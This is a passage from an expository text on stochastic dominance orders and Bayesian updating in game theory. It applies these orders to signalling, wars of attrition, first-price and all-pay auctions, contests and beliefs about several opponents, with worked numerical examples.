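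To prove that the inequality is necessary, suppose it fails for some pair of types t < t′, and suppose an observer gives each of them probability one half. The posterior odds of t′ against t are p(x|t′)/p(x|t) after x and p(y|t′)/p(y|t) after y, so the odds are lower after x. Because there are only two possible types, the belief after x then puts less probability on the higher type, and so it does not first-order stochastically dominate the belief after y.

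A two-point prior works because it removes every other type. With three types, a large shift towards the strong type can hide a shift from middling to weak, as in the move from A to B. Two-point priors also explain why weakening the conclusion would not relax the condition. Milgrom notes that second-order stochastic dominance, which compares only the expected values of increasing concave functions, leads to the same requirement, because the two kinds of dominance coincide when there are two types. The same is true of comparing averages.

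A modeller who has settled on one prior may need only a weaker condition. Suppose strong opponents always hold a military parade, weak ones hold one a third of the time as a bluff, and middling ones hold one a quarter of the time. An observer with prior A moves to B after a parade and to (0.4, 0.6, 0) without one. B dominates (0.4, 0.6, 0) in FOSD, so for this observer a parade is a sign of strength. But an observer who has ruled out the strong type, and thinks the other two equally likely, puts the probability of a middling opponent at 43% after a parade and 53% without one. In this example a parade is a sign of strength from any prior under which a middling opponent is at most eight times as likely as a strong one. That may be enough for a game with one round. Over several rounds the condition may stop holding, because each posterior becomes the next prior, and a long quiet spell can make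 the strong type very unlikely.

By the theorem, if the signals are numbers, higher signals are at least as good news from every prior exactly when the signal distributions have the MLRP with the opponent's type as the parameter. Milgrom also shows that a strict version of the property covers vague reports. If an observer learns only that the opponent's military spending lies in some range, raising either end of the range without lowering the other makes the report more favourable, so an observer can still rank rounded figures.

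### When a higher signal is worse news

A noisy measure of strength does not always rise with strength in the required sense. In a simple example from Milgrom, a venture's profit equals the manager's effort, which lies between 0 and 0.9, plus luck, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A profit of 1 reveals that the manager made no effort, which is less than the effort of 0.1 revealed by a profit of 0.1.

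By Milgrom's theorem, without the MLRP some prior produces a failure, but this could be true only of unusual priors. Chambers and Healy (2011) rule this out in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior*. They show that for every prior over a bounded range that is not already certain, there is a signal structure, with several natural properties, in which the posterior after some lower signal dominates the posterior after a higher one. So no choice of bounded prior can replace an assumption about the signals.

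*Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (Heinsalu, 2019) gives an example that works for every such prior on a given range. Strength lies between 0 and 1, and the signal is strength plus independent noise. The density of the noise falls steadily from 1 to 1/3 as the noise goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1/3 until the noise reaches 2. If the signal is 2, the noise is between 1 and 2 whatever the opponent's strength, and all values in that range are equally likely, so the observer learns nothing. If the signal is 1, a stronger opponent needs less noise, and smaller noise is more likely, so the observer's belief moves up. With strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three types, an observer with prior A stays at A after a signal of 2 but moves to (0.15, 0.40, 0.45) after a signal of 1.

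The noise density in this example is not log-concave, because its logarithm falls and then levels off. Log-concave noise, such as normal noise, would prevent the reversal by giving the signal the MLRP. Heavy-tailed noise can cause the reversal over a long stretch of signals. If the noise is at least 1 and has density 1/e² at each value e, a signal of 2 is four times as likely from an opponent of strength 1 as from one of strength 0. This factor falls to 2.25 at a signal of 3 and to 1.23 at a signal of 10, so the observer should attribute a very large signal mostly to noise.

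Heinsalu also gives conditions that rule out a full reversal without the MLRP. If the possible strengths fill an interval and the range of the noise is no wider than that interval, then any higher signal either allows some top strengths that the lower one excludes or excludes some bottom strengths that the lower one allows. The posterior after the lower signal therefore cannot dominate the posterior after the higher signal in the FOSD sense, but the conditions do not guarantee that the higher signal's posterior dominates. The example does not meet the noise condition, because the noise has a range of 2 and strength has a range of 1.

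### Opponents who have not quit, and opponents who have not attacked

When a move reveals only that the opponent's type is above or below a cut-off, an ordering weaker than likelihood-ratio dominance is enough. In a war of attrition, two players compete for a prize, both pay for as long as the contest lasts, and the first to quit loses. A player's type is the value of the prize to that player. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, show why players with higher values hold out longer. If G(a) is the probability that the rival quits by time a, then planning to stay until a′ instead of a raises the chance of winning by G(a′) − G(a). The benefit of this higher chance is proportional to the value of the prize, while the expected extra cost is the same for every type, so the gain from staying longer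 rises with type. As long as the rival has not quit, a player therefore learns that the rival's type is above a cut-off that rises over time.

Hazard-rate dominance is the ordering that still holds after a player sees that the rival has stayed in. Given the rival's plan for each type, a player's payoff from staying until some later date is lower the longer the rival would hold out. If one belief about the rival hazard-rate dominates another, it still dominates in FOSD after the rival has stayed in, so every plan to continue has a lower expected payoff under that belief. A player with the higher belief therefore quits no later than one with the lower belief.

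FOSD between the initial beliefs does not guarantee this. A dominates (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) in FOSD. Suppose weak rivals quit on the first day, middling ones on the second and strong ones never. The prize is worth 10, and fighting costs 1 on the first day and 5.5 on the second. The first day is worth fighting under either belief. If the rival is still there on the second day, the chance that it is middling, and so about to quit, is 57% for a player who started from A and 50% for one who started from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The expected gain from fighting on the second day is 0.2 for the player who started from A and −0.5 for the other, so the player who started from A fights longer despite having expected a stronger rival.

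When both players adjust, the orderings lead to different predictions about who gives way. In *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, Myatt (2005) compares two players whose values come from different distributions. The basic game has many equilibria, including some in which one player threatens to fight forever and the other quits at once. Myatt therefore changes the game slightly, for example by adding a distant deadline, so that only one equilibrium remains. Let R(v) be the probability that the stronger player's value exceeds v, divided by the same probability for the weaker player.

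| Condition on R(v) | What the weaker player does |
|---|---|
| At least 1 everywhere (FOSD) | Quits at the start with positive probability |
| Never falls as v rises (hazard-rate dominance) | Plans to quit earlier than a rival with the same value |
| Rises without limit | Almost always quits at the start, as the change to the game becomes negligible |

The last condition can hold when the difference between the players is small. If values are exponential with means of 1 and 1.1, R(v) grows like exp(0.09v), so the player with the lower mean gives up at once, even when that player's actual value is higher. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, ranks players by hazard rates in the upper tails of the distributions and finds that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make that player stronger. The weaker player's instant exit depends on the change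 to the game being very small. With a larger change, the exit in Myatt's 2005 examples is rapid but not instant. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero also argue that two common changes, adding players who never quit and making winners pay partly for their own planned stopping time, single out one equilibrium only if values are bounded. For exponential values, the prediction is better supported when the contest has a deadline.

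If every opponent above some strength would have attacked by now, an observer who has seen no attack learns instead that this opponent is below that cut-off. Reverse-hazard-rate dominance is the ordering that this update preserves. B dominates A in the hazard-rate order but not in the reverse-hazard-rate order, so someone whose belief changes from A to B will expect a stronger rival throughout a war of attrition but may expect a weaker one after a period of peace.

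The same division applies to evidence that shifts the odds without ruling anything out. A move that higher types are at least as likely to make as lower types preserves hazard-rate dominance. For any threshold, let c be the posterior probability under f that the type is above it. Let the gain be (1 − c)p(x|t) for types above the threshold and −c × p(x|t) for types at or below it. Its expected value under f is zero. As the type rises, the gain changes sign once and never falls after becoming positive, so hazard-rate dominance ensures that its expected value under g is not negative. The posterior probability under g that the type is above the threshold is therefore at least c. By the mirror-image argument, a move that higher types are at most as likely to make as lower types preserves reverse-hazard-rate dominance.

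Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that two beliefs ordered only by FOSD can lose that ordering after the same evidence, even when it favours strong types. In their example, with types listed from weakest to strongest, the prior (0, 2/3, 1/3) dominates (2/3, 0, 1/3). After a signal with likelihoods 1/4, 1/2 and 1, the posteriors are (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (1/3, 0, 2/3), and neither dominates the other.

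### What players expect each other to conclude

Players may also need to predict how others will respond to evidence. Suppose player 1 holds belief A about a third party, player 2 holds belief C, and each knows the other's belief. If weak, middling and strong types are scored 1, 2 and 3, player 1's mean estimate of the third party's type is 2 and player 2's is 2.25. A scout will report "high" with probability 0.2 if the third party is weak, 0.5 if middling and 0.8 if strong, and will otherwise report "low". Player 2's estimate will become 2.56 after "high" and 1.84 after "low". Player 1 thinks the two reports are equally likely, and so expects player 2's estimate to average 2.20. With a better scout, whose probabilities of reporting "high" are 0, 0.5 and 1, player 1 expects it to average 2.09.

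Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that this holds generally. If likelihood-ratio dominance ranks two players' priors and the signals have the MLRP, each player expects the other's estimate to move towards their own, but not past it. The more informative the signal, the further each expects the other's estimate to move. (One signal is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second.) Both players also expect the gap between their estimates to shrink, although a particular report may widen it.

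Each part of the result depends on a different assumption. Player 2's estimate rises with the signal because the signal has the MLRP. Player 1 expects a weaker third party and so thinks high signals are less likely than player 2 does. Player 1 therefore expects player 2's estimate after the report to be at most 2.25, which is player 2's own expectation of it. This step requires only an FOSD ranking of the priors.

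Player 2's average estimate does not fall below player 1's because Bayes' rule preserves the likelihood-ratio ranking of their beliefs. After every report, player 2's estimate is therefore at least as high as player 1's. Player 1's estimate averages 2 over the reports, so player 2's must average at least 2. This argument works for any signal, but it fails if the beliefs are ranked only by FOSD. Suppose player 2 holds B, with an estimate of 2.4, and the scout will reveal only whether the third party is strong. Player 2's estimate will become 3 if the third party is strong and 1.5 otherwise. Player 1 gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and so expects player 2's estimate to average 1.95, below player 1's own estimate of 2.

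Without the MLRP, a player may even expect evidence to move the other player's estimate further from their own. In an example from the 2019 version of the paper, types are scored 0, 1 and 2. The first player assigns 90% probability to type 0 and 10% to type 1, while the second assigns 80% to type 2 and 20% to type 1. A signal reveals only whether the type is 1. The first player sees a 90% chance that the signal will rule out type 1, which would raise the second player's estimate to 2, and a 10% chance that it will confirm type 1, which would lower that estimate to 1. The first player therefore expects the second's estimate to rise from 1.8 to 1.9 on average.

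Kartik, Lee and Suen apply the theorem to games in which one side knows more than the other. An opponent who exaggerates its strength knows that its true type is lower than observers believe, so it expects independent evidence to bring their belief back down. The better that evidence is, the less the opponent gains by exaggerating. Under the paper's conditions, better evidence therefore leads opponents to put fewer resources into displays of strength, and every type of opponent is better off.

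### Play over several rounds

When a player chooses repeatedly, a round-by-round argument works only if a belief that starts higher stays higher. Krishnamurthy studies a single decision-maker who tracks a hidden state through noisy observations. To derive rising choices, Krishnamurthy first shows that updating preserves the likelihood-ratio order of beliefs, then gives conditions under which the value of future play, and then the best action, moves in one direction with the belief. If the hidden state can change between rounds, as when an opponent rearms, the order must survive that change too. It does if the probabilities of next round's state, given this round's, have the MLRP, by the same composition identity that carried beliefs about types over to actions.

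These inferences are harder to draw when the opponent anticipates them. Suppose a weak opponent gains 1 from mobilising now and a strong one gains 3. In the next round, others prepare for a strong opponent's attack if they recognise it, so it loses up to 4, in proportion to how sure they are. If observers took mobilisation as proof of strength and its absence as proof of weakness, the total gain from mobilising would be 1 for a weak opponent and −1 for a strong one. A weak opponent loses nothing by being mistaken for a strong one, so it always mobilises. Mobilisation can therefore never be a sign of strength, even though strong opponents gain more from it directly. A strong opponent who held back would reveal its strength, so in equilibrium it mobilises too and observers learn nothing.

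Increasing differences in each round's payoff therefore do not guarantee that higher types take higher actions in a dynamic game. The gain from a higher action includes its effect on what others later believe and do, and if this total gain is positive for one type, it must also be positive for every higher type. The war of attrition meets this condition without further assumptions, because a player can influence the rival only by staying in, and the gain from staying longer rises with the value of the prize whatever the rival's plan.

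## Bidding and competing against a stronger rival

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A bidder who values the object at v and bids b gains v − b by winning and nothing by losing. Let H(b) be the probability that the rival bids no more than b. If the bidder wins ties, the expected payoff is (v − b)H(b). A higher bid therefore wins more often but earns less when it wins.

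Suppose the rival bids 1, 2 or 3, with the probabilities in A, B or C, and the bidder values the object at 2.9. The expected payoffs are:

| Rival's bids | Bid 1 | Bid 2 | Bid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.63 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.495 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.36 | −0.1 |

The best bid is 2 against A or C but 1 against B, even though B is a higher distribution of bids than A in the FOSD sense.

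Raising a bid from b to b′ is worthwhile when (v − b′)H(b′) is at least (v − b)H(b), or

H(b′)/H(b) ≥ (v − b)/(v − b′).

For a step from 1 to 2, the right side is 1.9/0.9 = 2.11. The left side is 2.33 under A, 2 under B and 2.75 under C. The ratio of winning probabilities matters rather than their difference, because the bidder pays the extra unit only after winning. A bidder who rarely wins with a low bid therefore gives up little by raising it.

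For bids b < b′, H(b)/H(b′) is the probability that the rival bids at most b, given that the rival bids at most b′. Reverse-hazard-rate dominance compares these conditional probabilities. If the new distribution of rival bids dominates the old one in that order, H(b′)/H(b) is at least as high as before for every such pair of bids, and the best bid does not fall. If the order fails for some pair, then for some value v, (v − b)/(v − b′) lies strictly between the old and new ratios H(b′)/H(b). A bidder with that value who had to choose between b and b′ would pick b′ before the change and b after it.

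The same conclusion follows from the incremental gain. Raising the bid from 1 to 2 changes the payoff by −1, 0.9 or 0 when the rival bids 1, 2 or 3 respectively. As the rival's bid rises, this gain is constant while it is negative and then stays nonnegative. Reverse-hazard-rate dominance was enough in that case.

Whether a bidder bids less against B than against A depends on the bidder's value:

| Rival's bids | Bid 2 if value is at least | Bid 3 if value is at least |
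|---|---|---|
| A | 2.75 | 5.33 |
| C | 2.57 | 4.22 |
| B | 3.00 | 3.67 |

Both cut-offs are lower against C than against A, so nobody bids less against C. Against B, bidders with values between 2.75 and 3 bid less than they would against A, while those with values between 3.67 and 5.33 bid more.

In *Asymmetric Auctions*, Maskin and Riley (2000) differentiate the logarithm of the payoff when bids can take any value. The best bid then satisfies h(b)/H(b) = 1/(v − b), where h is the density of the rival's bids. The left side is the reverse hazard rate of those bids.

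### Equilibrium between unequal bidders

The rival's bids also depend on the rival's beliefs. The earlier equilibrium argument for FOSD does not apply here because it needed strategic complements, and in a first-price auction higher bids by the rival can lower the best reply. Arozamena and Cantillon (2000), in *Investment Incentives in Procurement Auctions*, study firms that can cut their costs before bidding for a contract. They find that best responses in these auctions are not monotonic, but that when one firm becomes stronger, the auctions still behave like games with monotonic best responses.

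Maskin and Riley consider two bidders who draw their values independently from different distributions that both know. The stronger bidder's distribution reverse-hazard-rate dominates the weaker bidder's, a condition they call conditional stochastic dominance. In equilibrium, the weaker bidder bids more than the stronger one would with the same value. Compared with how they would bid against an equal, the weaker bidder bids more against the stronger one, and the stronger bidder bids less against the weaker one. The stronger bidder's bid distribution still dominates the weaker bidder's in the FOSD sense, because the stronger bidder tends to have higher values.

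One of their examples has a closed-form solution. Suppose the weaker bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 0.75 and the stronger bidder's is uniform between 0 and 1.5. Against a rival with the same value distribution, either would bid half their value, so a bidder with a value of 0.75 would bid 0.375. When the two face each other, the weaker bidder bids 0.5 at that value and the stronger one bids 0.32.

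To see why, suppose both bidders started by bidding half their value. The stronger bidder's bids would go up to 0.75, while the weaker bidder would never bid above 0.375. The stronger bidder can therefore lower its highest bids and still be sure of winning. Its bids are then closer together, so a small increase by the weaker bidder beats more of them, and the weaker bidder bids more. In equilibrium, both bidders' highest bid is 0.5.

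The general argument compares the values at which the two bidders make the same bid. Let x(b) be the value at which the stronger bidder bids b, and y(b) the value at which the weaker one does. Write r for the reverse hazard rate of the stronger bidder's value and q for that of the weaker bidder's. The conditions for the best bids are

q(y)y′ = 1/(x − b) for the stronger bidder, and r(x)x′ = 1/(y − b) for the weaker one.

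If x and y are equal at some bid, the right sides are equal too. When the dominance is strict, r is above q, so x′ is below y′. As the bid rises, x can therefore cross y only from above. Both bidders have the same highest bid, which each makes only with their highest possible value. If those highest values are equal, x and y meet at that bid, and x must be above y at bids just below it. There is no earlier crossing, because it would have left x below y. If the stronger bidder's highest value is larger, x is above y at the highest bid, and the same argument rules out a crossing. So x is above y at every lower bid, which means the stronger bidder needs a higher value to make the same bid.

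Lebrun (1998), in *Comparative Statics in First Price Auctions*, shows that if one bidder's distribution changes to one that reverse-hazard-rate dominates the original, and the range of possible values stays the same, both bidders' bids rise in the FOSD sense. The seller's expected revenue also rises.

Beliefs about the rival don't have this effect in an open auction, where bidders call out rising bids. Each bidder does best to stay in until the price reaches their value, whatever they think of the rival. Maskin and Riley show that the stronger bidder prefers the open auction and the weaker bidder prefers sealed bids. They report that buyers who saw themselves as strong wanted an open format for the US spectrum auctions. In the Pacific Northwest, timber firms with neighbouring tracts lobbied successfully against sealed bids.

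### How much dominance the ranking of bids needs

FOSD between the value distributions is necessary but not sufficient for the weaker bidder to bid more at every value. Kirkegaard (2008) proves this in *Asymmetric First Price Auctions* by comparing the bidders' payoffs.

Suppose the two bidders' values have the same range, starting at 0, with distribution functions F for bidder 1 and G for bidder 2. Let U(v) and W(v) be their equilibrium payoffs when their value is v. As v rises, a bidder's payoff grows at a rate equal to the probability of winning. The payoff is that probability times v − b, where b is the bid, so its proportional growth rate is 1/(v − b). Whoever bids more at a given value therefore has the payoff with the higher proportional growth rate.

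Now suppose bidder 2 bids more at every value below the highest. Then U/W falls as v rises. Both bidders make the same bid and earn the same payoff at the highest value, so U/W ends at 1 and must be above 1 before that. But U/W is also below G(v)/F(v), for two reasons:

- Bidder 1's bid b beats only some of the types of bidder 2 with values below v, so U is less than (v − b)G(v).
- Bidder 2 could copy that bid and beat every type of bidder 1 with a value below v, so W is at least (v − b)F(v).

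So G(v)/F(v) is above 1 for every v below the highest value, which means that bidder 1's distribution dominates bidder 2's in FOSD.

FOSD does not guarantee that the weaker bidder, bidder 2, bids more at every value. In one of Kirkegaard's examples, F(v) = v − 0.4v²(1 − v²) and G(v) = v + 0.4v²(1 − v²) for values between 0 and 1. FOSD holds, but G/F rises from 1 to about 1.36 and then falls back to 1. If bidder 2 bid more at every value, U/W would increase as v fell towards 0 while staying below G/F. This is impossible because G/F returns to 1 as v approaches 0, so the stronger bidder must bid more at some low values. Kirkegaard shows that the bid functions cannot cross more often than G/F has interior peaks and troughs. Since G/F has one peak and no troughs, they cross only once.

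Reverse-hazard-rate dominance is sufficient but not necessary. Ceesay, Doni and Menicucci (2024), in *Asymmetric Auctions with Discretely Distributed Valuations*, find the exact condition when each bidder has one of three equally spaced values. Let the stronger bidder have the low and middle values with probabilities l and m, and the weaker bidder with probabilities L and M. The stronger bidder is more likely to have the high value. The weaker bidder bids more at the middle value if and only if

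l/(l + m) ≤ L/(l + M).

Reverse-hazard-rate dominance would require l/(l + m) to be at most L/(L + M), which is a stricter upper limit when l is below L. At the high value, the weaker bidder bids more without any further condition.

If the stronger bidder's values follow B and the weaker bidder's follow A, both sides of the exact condition are 0.5, so it holds with equality. When the possible values are 1, 2 and 3, a bidder with value 2 randomises between 1 and 1.5 if stronger, and between 1 and 1.71 if weaker. The weaker bidder's highest bid is 2.1, compared with 2 against an equally strong rival. So although B lowers some best replies when the rival's bids are fixed, it does not make the weaker bidder less aggressive in equilibrium.

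If the stronger bidder's distribution is slightly more lopsided, with probabilities (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), the left side of the condition rises to 0.67 and exceeds the right side, which stays at 0.5. The weaker bidder with the middle value now makes the lowest bid 15% of the time, while the stronger bidder with that value almost never does.

### Higher values, lower revenue

A rise in the bidders' values can even reduce the seller's revenue. *Revenue comparison in asymmetric auctions with discrete valuations* (Doni and Menicucci, 2012) gives an example in which two bidders each value the object at 100 or 200 with equal probability, and expected revenue is 125. If both low values rise to 105, and the high values rise to 205 for one bidder and 400 for the other, expected revenue falls to about 123.1.

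The fall in revenue comes from the jump to 400. If that were the only change, revenue would be about 118. Both before and after the jump, low-value bidders bid 100 and high-value bidders randomise between 100 and 150. The bidder whose high value is still 200 is indifferent among those bids only if the other bidder randomises as before. But a bidder with a value of 400 gains more from winning, and so is indifferent only if higher bids add less to the chance of winning than they used to. The rival must therefore bid lower, and with a value of 200 now bids 100 two-thirds of the time.

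This is consistent with Lebrun's result because the change satisfies FOSD but not reverse-hazard-rate dominance. It moves one bidder's distribution over values of 100, 200 and 400 from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0.5). If this bidder's value is known to be at most 200, then 100 and 200 were equally likely before the change, but only 100 is possible after it.

### When everyone pays

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays their bid. Economists use it to model lobbying and other contests in which the losers cannot recover what they spent. The expected payoff is vH(b) − b, and raising the bid from b to b′ changes it by

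v[H(b′) − H(b)] − (b′ − b).

The gain now depends on the probability that the rival's bid is between the two bids, not on a ratio. If the rival's bids follow C instead of A, this probability falls from 0.4 to 0.35 for bids of 1 and 2 but rises from 0.3 to 0.45 for bids of 2 and 3.

Suppose a bidder can also stay out by bidding nothing. A bidder with a value of 2.9 does best to bid 2 against A but stay out against C. A bidder with a value of 3.2 does best to bid 2 against A and 3 against C. So although C likelihood-ratio dominates A, facing C instead of A makes the first bidder drop out and the second bid more.

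Likelihood-ratio dominance is not enough because the incremental gain from a higher bid changes sign twice as the rival's bid rises. For the bidder with a value of 2.9, raising the bid from 1 to 2 changes the payoff by −1 if the rival bids 1, by 1.9 if the rival bids 2, and by −1 if the rival bids 3. In a first-price auction, the change when the rival bids 3 would be 0, because a losing bidder pays nothing.

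The same split appears in equilibrium. *Cross and Double Cross* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2007) studies auctions in which the distribution of bidders' values rises in the likelihood-ratio order. Every type then bids more in first-price auctions, but in all-pay auctions bidders with low values bid less and those with high values bid more.

With two bidders who draw values from the same continuous distribution, the equilibrium bids show why. In the first-price auction, a bidder with value v bids the rival's average value, given that the rival's value is below v. Reverse-hazard-rate dominance is enough to raise this average for every v. In the all-pay auction, the bid is the same average multiplied by the probability that the rival's value is below v. The bid can therefore rise or fall when the rival becomes stronger, because the average rises while the probability falls.

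For example, let values lie between 0 and 1, and let their density change from 1 everywhere to 2v.

| Own value | First-price bid, before | First-price bid, after | All-pay bid, before | All-pay bid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.180 | 0.144 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.486 |

All-pay bids fall for values below 0.75 and rise for values above it. In general, if the density changes from f to g, the all-pay bid at v changes by the integral of x[g(x) − f(x)] from 0 to v. Under likelihood-ratio dominance, g − f changes sign once, from negative to positive, so the integral first falls and then rises. At the highest value, the integral equals the increase in the average value, which is positive. Bids therefore fall for values below a single cutoff and rise for values above it. Under FOSD alone, g − f may change sign several times,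 and so may the change in the bid.

Hopkins and Kornienko find a similar effect among competing firms that do not know each other's costs, where a shift towards lower costs can raise prices. They also show that when values become less dispersed, bidders with high values may bid less in both kinds of auction.

### Contests with an element of luck

The highest bid always wins in the auctions above, whereas in many contests more effort only raises the chance of winning. How a player responds to a stronger rival in these contests depends on how luck affects the outcome.

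Kirkegaard (2024), in *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests*, assumes that each player's performance is drawn from either a good distribution or a bad one, and that effort raises the probability of drawing from the good one. With two players who face the same two distributions, each player's best effort does not depend on the rival, so no ordering of beliefs about the rival is needed. Suppose a good draw beats a bad one with probability w. Replacing one's own bad draw with a good one raises the chance of winning from 1/2 to w if the rival has a bad draw, and from 1 − w to 1/2 if the rival has a good one. The gain is w − 1/2 in both cases.

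With three or more players, efforts are strategic substitutes. For example, if a good draw almost always beats a bad one, a good draw in a three-player contest adds about 2/3 to the chance of winning when neither rival has one, 1/2 when one does, and 1/3 when both do. Kirkegaard shows that when the players are alike and their shared type distribution rises in FOSD, every type's effort falls or stays the same in the symmetric equilibrium. Expected performance still rises or stays the same, because stronger types are more common. So no type responds to the FOSD increase with more effort, whereas in the all-pay auction types can respond in opposite directions even under likelihood-ratio dominance.

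In a different model, a tournament, each player's output is effort plus a random skill that not even the player knows in advance, and the highest output wins. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, note from earlier work that two players choose the same effort however unequal their skill distributions are. This is because extra effort changes who wins only when the two outputs would otherwise be almost equal, and a near-tie is equally likely for both players.

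A stronger rival can raise or lower this common effort. Suppose each player's skill is normally distributed with variance 1. At equal efforts, the density of a tie is 0.28 when the average skills are equal and 0.22 when they differ by 1. If the rival's average skill rises from one unit below the player's to the same level, the contest becomes closer and both players work harder. If it rises by another unit, the contest becomes more one-sided and both work less. Both changes are upward shifts in the likelihood-ratio order.

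Giebe and Gürtler then compare players of different strengths in contests with at least three players. They call one player stronger than another if the first player's skill distribution is higher in both the hazard-rate and the reverse-hazard-rate orders, and they describe the likelihood-ratio order as "unnecessarily strong" for their results. Stronger players work harder than weaker ones when the winner takes the only prize, but less hard when everyone except the last-placed player receives the same prize.

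Two players' incentives differ because of what each gains by overtaking a third. With a single prize, overtaking the third player helps only if one has also beaten the other rival. The stronger player is more often in this position, and reverse hazard rates determine the comparison. When only last place goes unrewarded, overtaking the third player helps only if one has lost to the other rival. The weaker player is more often in this position, and hazard rates determine the comparison. In examples with exponentially distributed skills that average 2, 1 and 0.67, the players' respective efforts are 0.148, 0.133 and 0.107 when the winner takes all, and 0.195, 0.308 and 0.339 when only the last-placed player gets nothing.

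## Beliefs about several opponents at once

When a player faces several opponents, the player's belief is a joint distribution, which gives a probability to each combination of the opponents' types. One combination is higher than another if no opponent's type is lower in it and at least one is higher. Some combinations cannot be compared, such as (strong, weak) and (weak, strong).

FOSD extends to joint beliefs by replacing thresholds with sets that are closed upwards, meaning that raising any opponent's type never leaves the set. Belief g dominates belief f if g assigns every such set at least as much probability as f does. As before, this is equivalent to every function that is nondecreasing in each opponent's type having at least as high an expected value under g as under f. If two opponents can each be weak or strong, there are four sets to check: "the first is strong", "the second is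 strong", "both are strong" and "at least one is strong". If each opponent has three possible types, there are 18 sets to check.

Ranking beliefs about each opponent separately does not determine how the joint beliefs rank. Suppose a player first thinks that two opponents are either both strong or both weak, with equal probability, and then learns that exactly one is strong, but not which. The individual distributions are identical under both beliefs, since each opponent is strong with probability 0.5. But the probability that at least one is strong rises from 0.5 to 1, while the probability that both are strong falls from 0.5 to 0, so neither joint belief dominates the other. Whether the player should welcome the news depends on whether their defence fails against even one strong opponent or only when both are strong.

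If the opponents' types are independent, ranking each opponent separately is enough for FOSD, because each can be matched with a stronger version of itself without affecting the others. Without independence, a natural shortcut is to check weighted totals of the opponents' types. *The linear stochastic order and directed inference for multivariate ordered distributions* (2013) proves that for opponents with two types each, a weighted total and a threshold can describe every upward-closed set only if there are at most three opponents. With four, they cannot describe the set "the first two are both strong, or the last two are." The first two weights would have to add up to more than the threshold, and so would the last two, so all four would total more than twice the threshold. But the first and third weights together, and the second and fourth together, could not exceed the threshold, so all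 four would also total at most twice the threshold, which is a contradiction.

### The lattice inequality

For two combinations x and y, let x ∨ y take the higher of the two types for each opponent, and let x ∧ y take the lower. Belief g likelihood-ratio dominates belief f if

f(x)g(y) ≤ f(x ∧ y)g(x ∨ y) for all x and y.

With one opponent, this inequality is the cross-product condition. Karlin and Rinott (1980), in *Classes of orderings of measures and related correlation inequalities*, study densities that satisfy it with f = g.

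It may seem simpler to require that g/f never fall when any opponent's type rises. *On Iterated Lorenz Curves with Applications* (2025) uses a condition of this kind and notes that it differs from the standard order. The simpler condition does not guarantee even FOSD. Suppose two rivals compete for the same supplies, so that one is usually strong when the other is weak:

| First, second | Weak, weak | Strong, weak | Weak, strong | Strong, strong |
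|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| After | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ratio | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

After the player sees evidence that the first rival is strong, the probability that the second is strong drops from 0.5 to 0.32, even though the ratio of new to old probabilities never falls as either rival gets stronger. The lattice inequality fails when (strong, weak) is compared with (weak, strong), because 0.4 × 0.16 is greater than 0.1 × 0.16.

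The "before" belief does not dominate itself, because 0.4 × 0.4 is greater than 0.1 × 0.1. Every belief about a single opponent dominates itself, but a joint belief does so only if the opponents' types are positively related in a particular sense. When f has this property, the lattice inequality holds if g/f never falls. Joint beliefs with independent types have the property, so if the distribution of each opponent's type rises in the likelihood-ratio order, the joint belief does too.

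With one opponent, likelihood-ratio dominance still holds after news that rules out any set of types. With several, Whitt shows in *Multivariate monotone likelihood ratio and uniform conditional stochastic order* that it implies FOSD after conditioning on any sublattice, a set that contains x ∨ y and x ∧ y whenever it contains x and y. Separate reports on each opponent correspond to sublattices. The report "at least one of them is strong" does not, because it allows (strong, weak) and (weak, strong) but not (weak, weak). Suppose two independent opponents are each strong with probability 0.5, and the first one's probability rises to 0.8. After this report, the probability that the second is strong is 67% under the old belief but 56% under the new one, because the first opponent's strength is now more likely to explain the report.

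### The strongest opponent

Often the player cares about one number that summarises the opponents. In an auction it is the highest rival bid.

For n independent opponents with the same continuous distribution, the strongest has density nF(t)ⁿ⁻¹f(t). If the distribution changes from f to g, the ratio of the new density to the old is

[g(t)/f(t)] × [G(t)/F(t)]ⁿ⁻¹.

Under likelihood-ratio dominance, the first factor never falls as t rises. The second never falls either, because likelihood-ratio dominance implies reverse-hazard-rate dominance. The strongest opponent's distribution therefore also rises in the likelihood-ratio order. This holds in the running example, where the ratios of C to A for the stronger of two opponents are 0.44, 0.66 and 1.37.

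Adding another opponent with the same distribution also raises the maximum in this order, since the ratio of the new density to the old is F(t) times (n + 1)/n, which never decreases in t. Under A, a single opponent has probabilities (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), and the stronger of two has (0.09, 0.4, 0.51). In *Preservation of Some Stochastic Orders by Order Statistics*, Lillo, Nanda and Shaked (2000) obtain a stricter ranking among the members of one sample when the density is log-concave.

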